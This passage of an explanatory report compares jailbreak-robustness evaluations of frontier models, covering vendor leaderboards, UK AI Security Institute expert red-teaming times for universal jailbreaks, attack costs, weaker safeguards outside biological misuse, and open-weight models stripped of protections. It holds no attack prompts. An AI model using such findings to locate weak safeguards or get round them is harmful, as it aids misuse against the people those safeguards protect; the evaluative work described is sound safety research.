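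A security vendor's ranking partly agrees with FAR.AI's. In August, F5 Labs (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had entered its leaderboard at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. An undated version of the same ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, lists the newer Grok 4.7 High in third place. A poor result for one version is therefore weak evidence about a company's next one.

### Hours of expert work

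The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its specialists look for new attacks and adapt them to each system, which FAR.AI's test does not do. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) measures robustness by how long the team needs to find a universal jailbreak.

One model took about ten minutes to break. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Davies says that by December 2025 the team had broken every model it had tested. A safeguard can therefore improve greatly and still fail against a determined specialist. The models that held in FAR.AI's test came out later, so these results don't show that the institute could break them.

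Time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. The ten-minute break used a public attack the team already knew, so blocking that one attack could have raised the time considerably without making the model much stronger against new ones. The recorded hours also exclude the attackers' years of prior experience.

Even so, they are a useful check on FAR.AI's prices. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $1,400, about a tenth of the $14,200 limit. The two figures concern different models, but they illustrate how a skilled, adaptive attack could cost less than random search.

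Davies also found large differences within a single model. Getting help with a narrow set of biological misuse requests took about five hours, while getting help with other harmful requests took about ten minutes. FAR.AI tested only areas where developers have invested heavily, so finding no universal jailbreaks there is poor evidence about safeguards against fraud, harassment or other misuse.

More capable models were only slightly harder to break. In data from a competition with Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate work by companies, especially separate classifiers and extra safety training. Timm and colleagues also attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences.

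These gains mostly apply to models that stay on a company's servers. Davies reports much less progress when attackers can change a model's weights, because they can then remove its protections. According to the summary of the talk, downloadable models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, also reports that downloadable models did worst on Gray Swan's tracker, though that finding covers their behaviour as autonomous agents as well as their resistance to jailbreaks.
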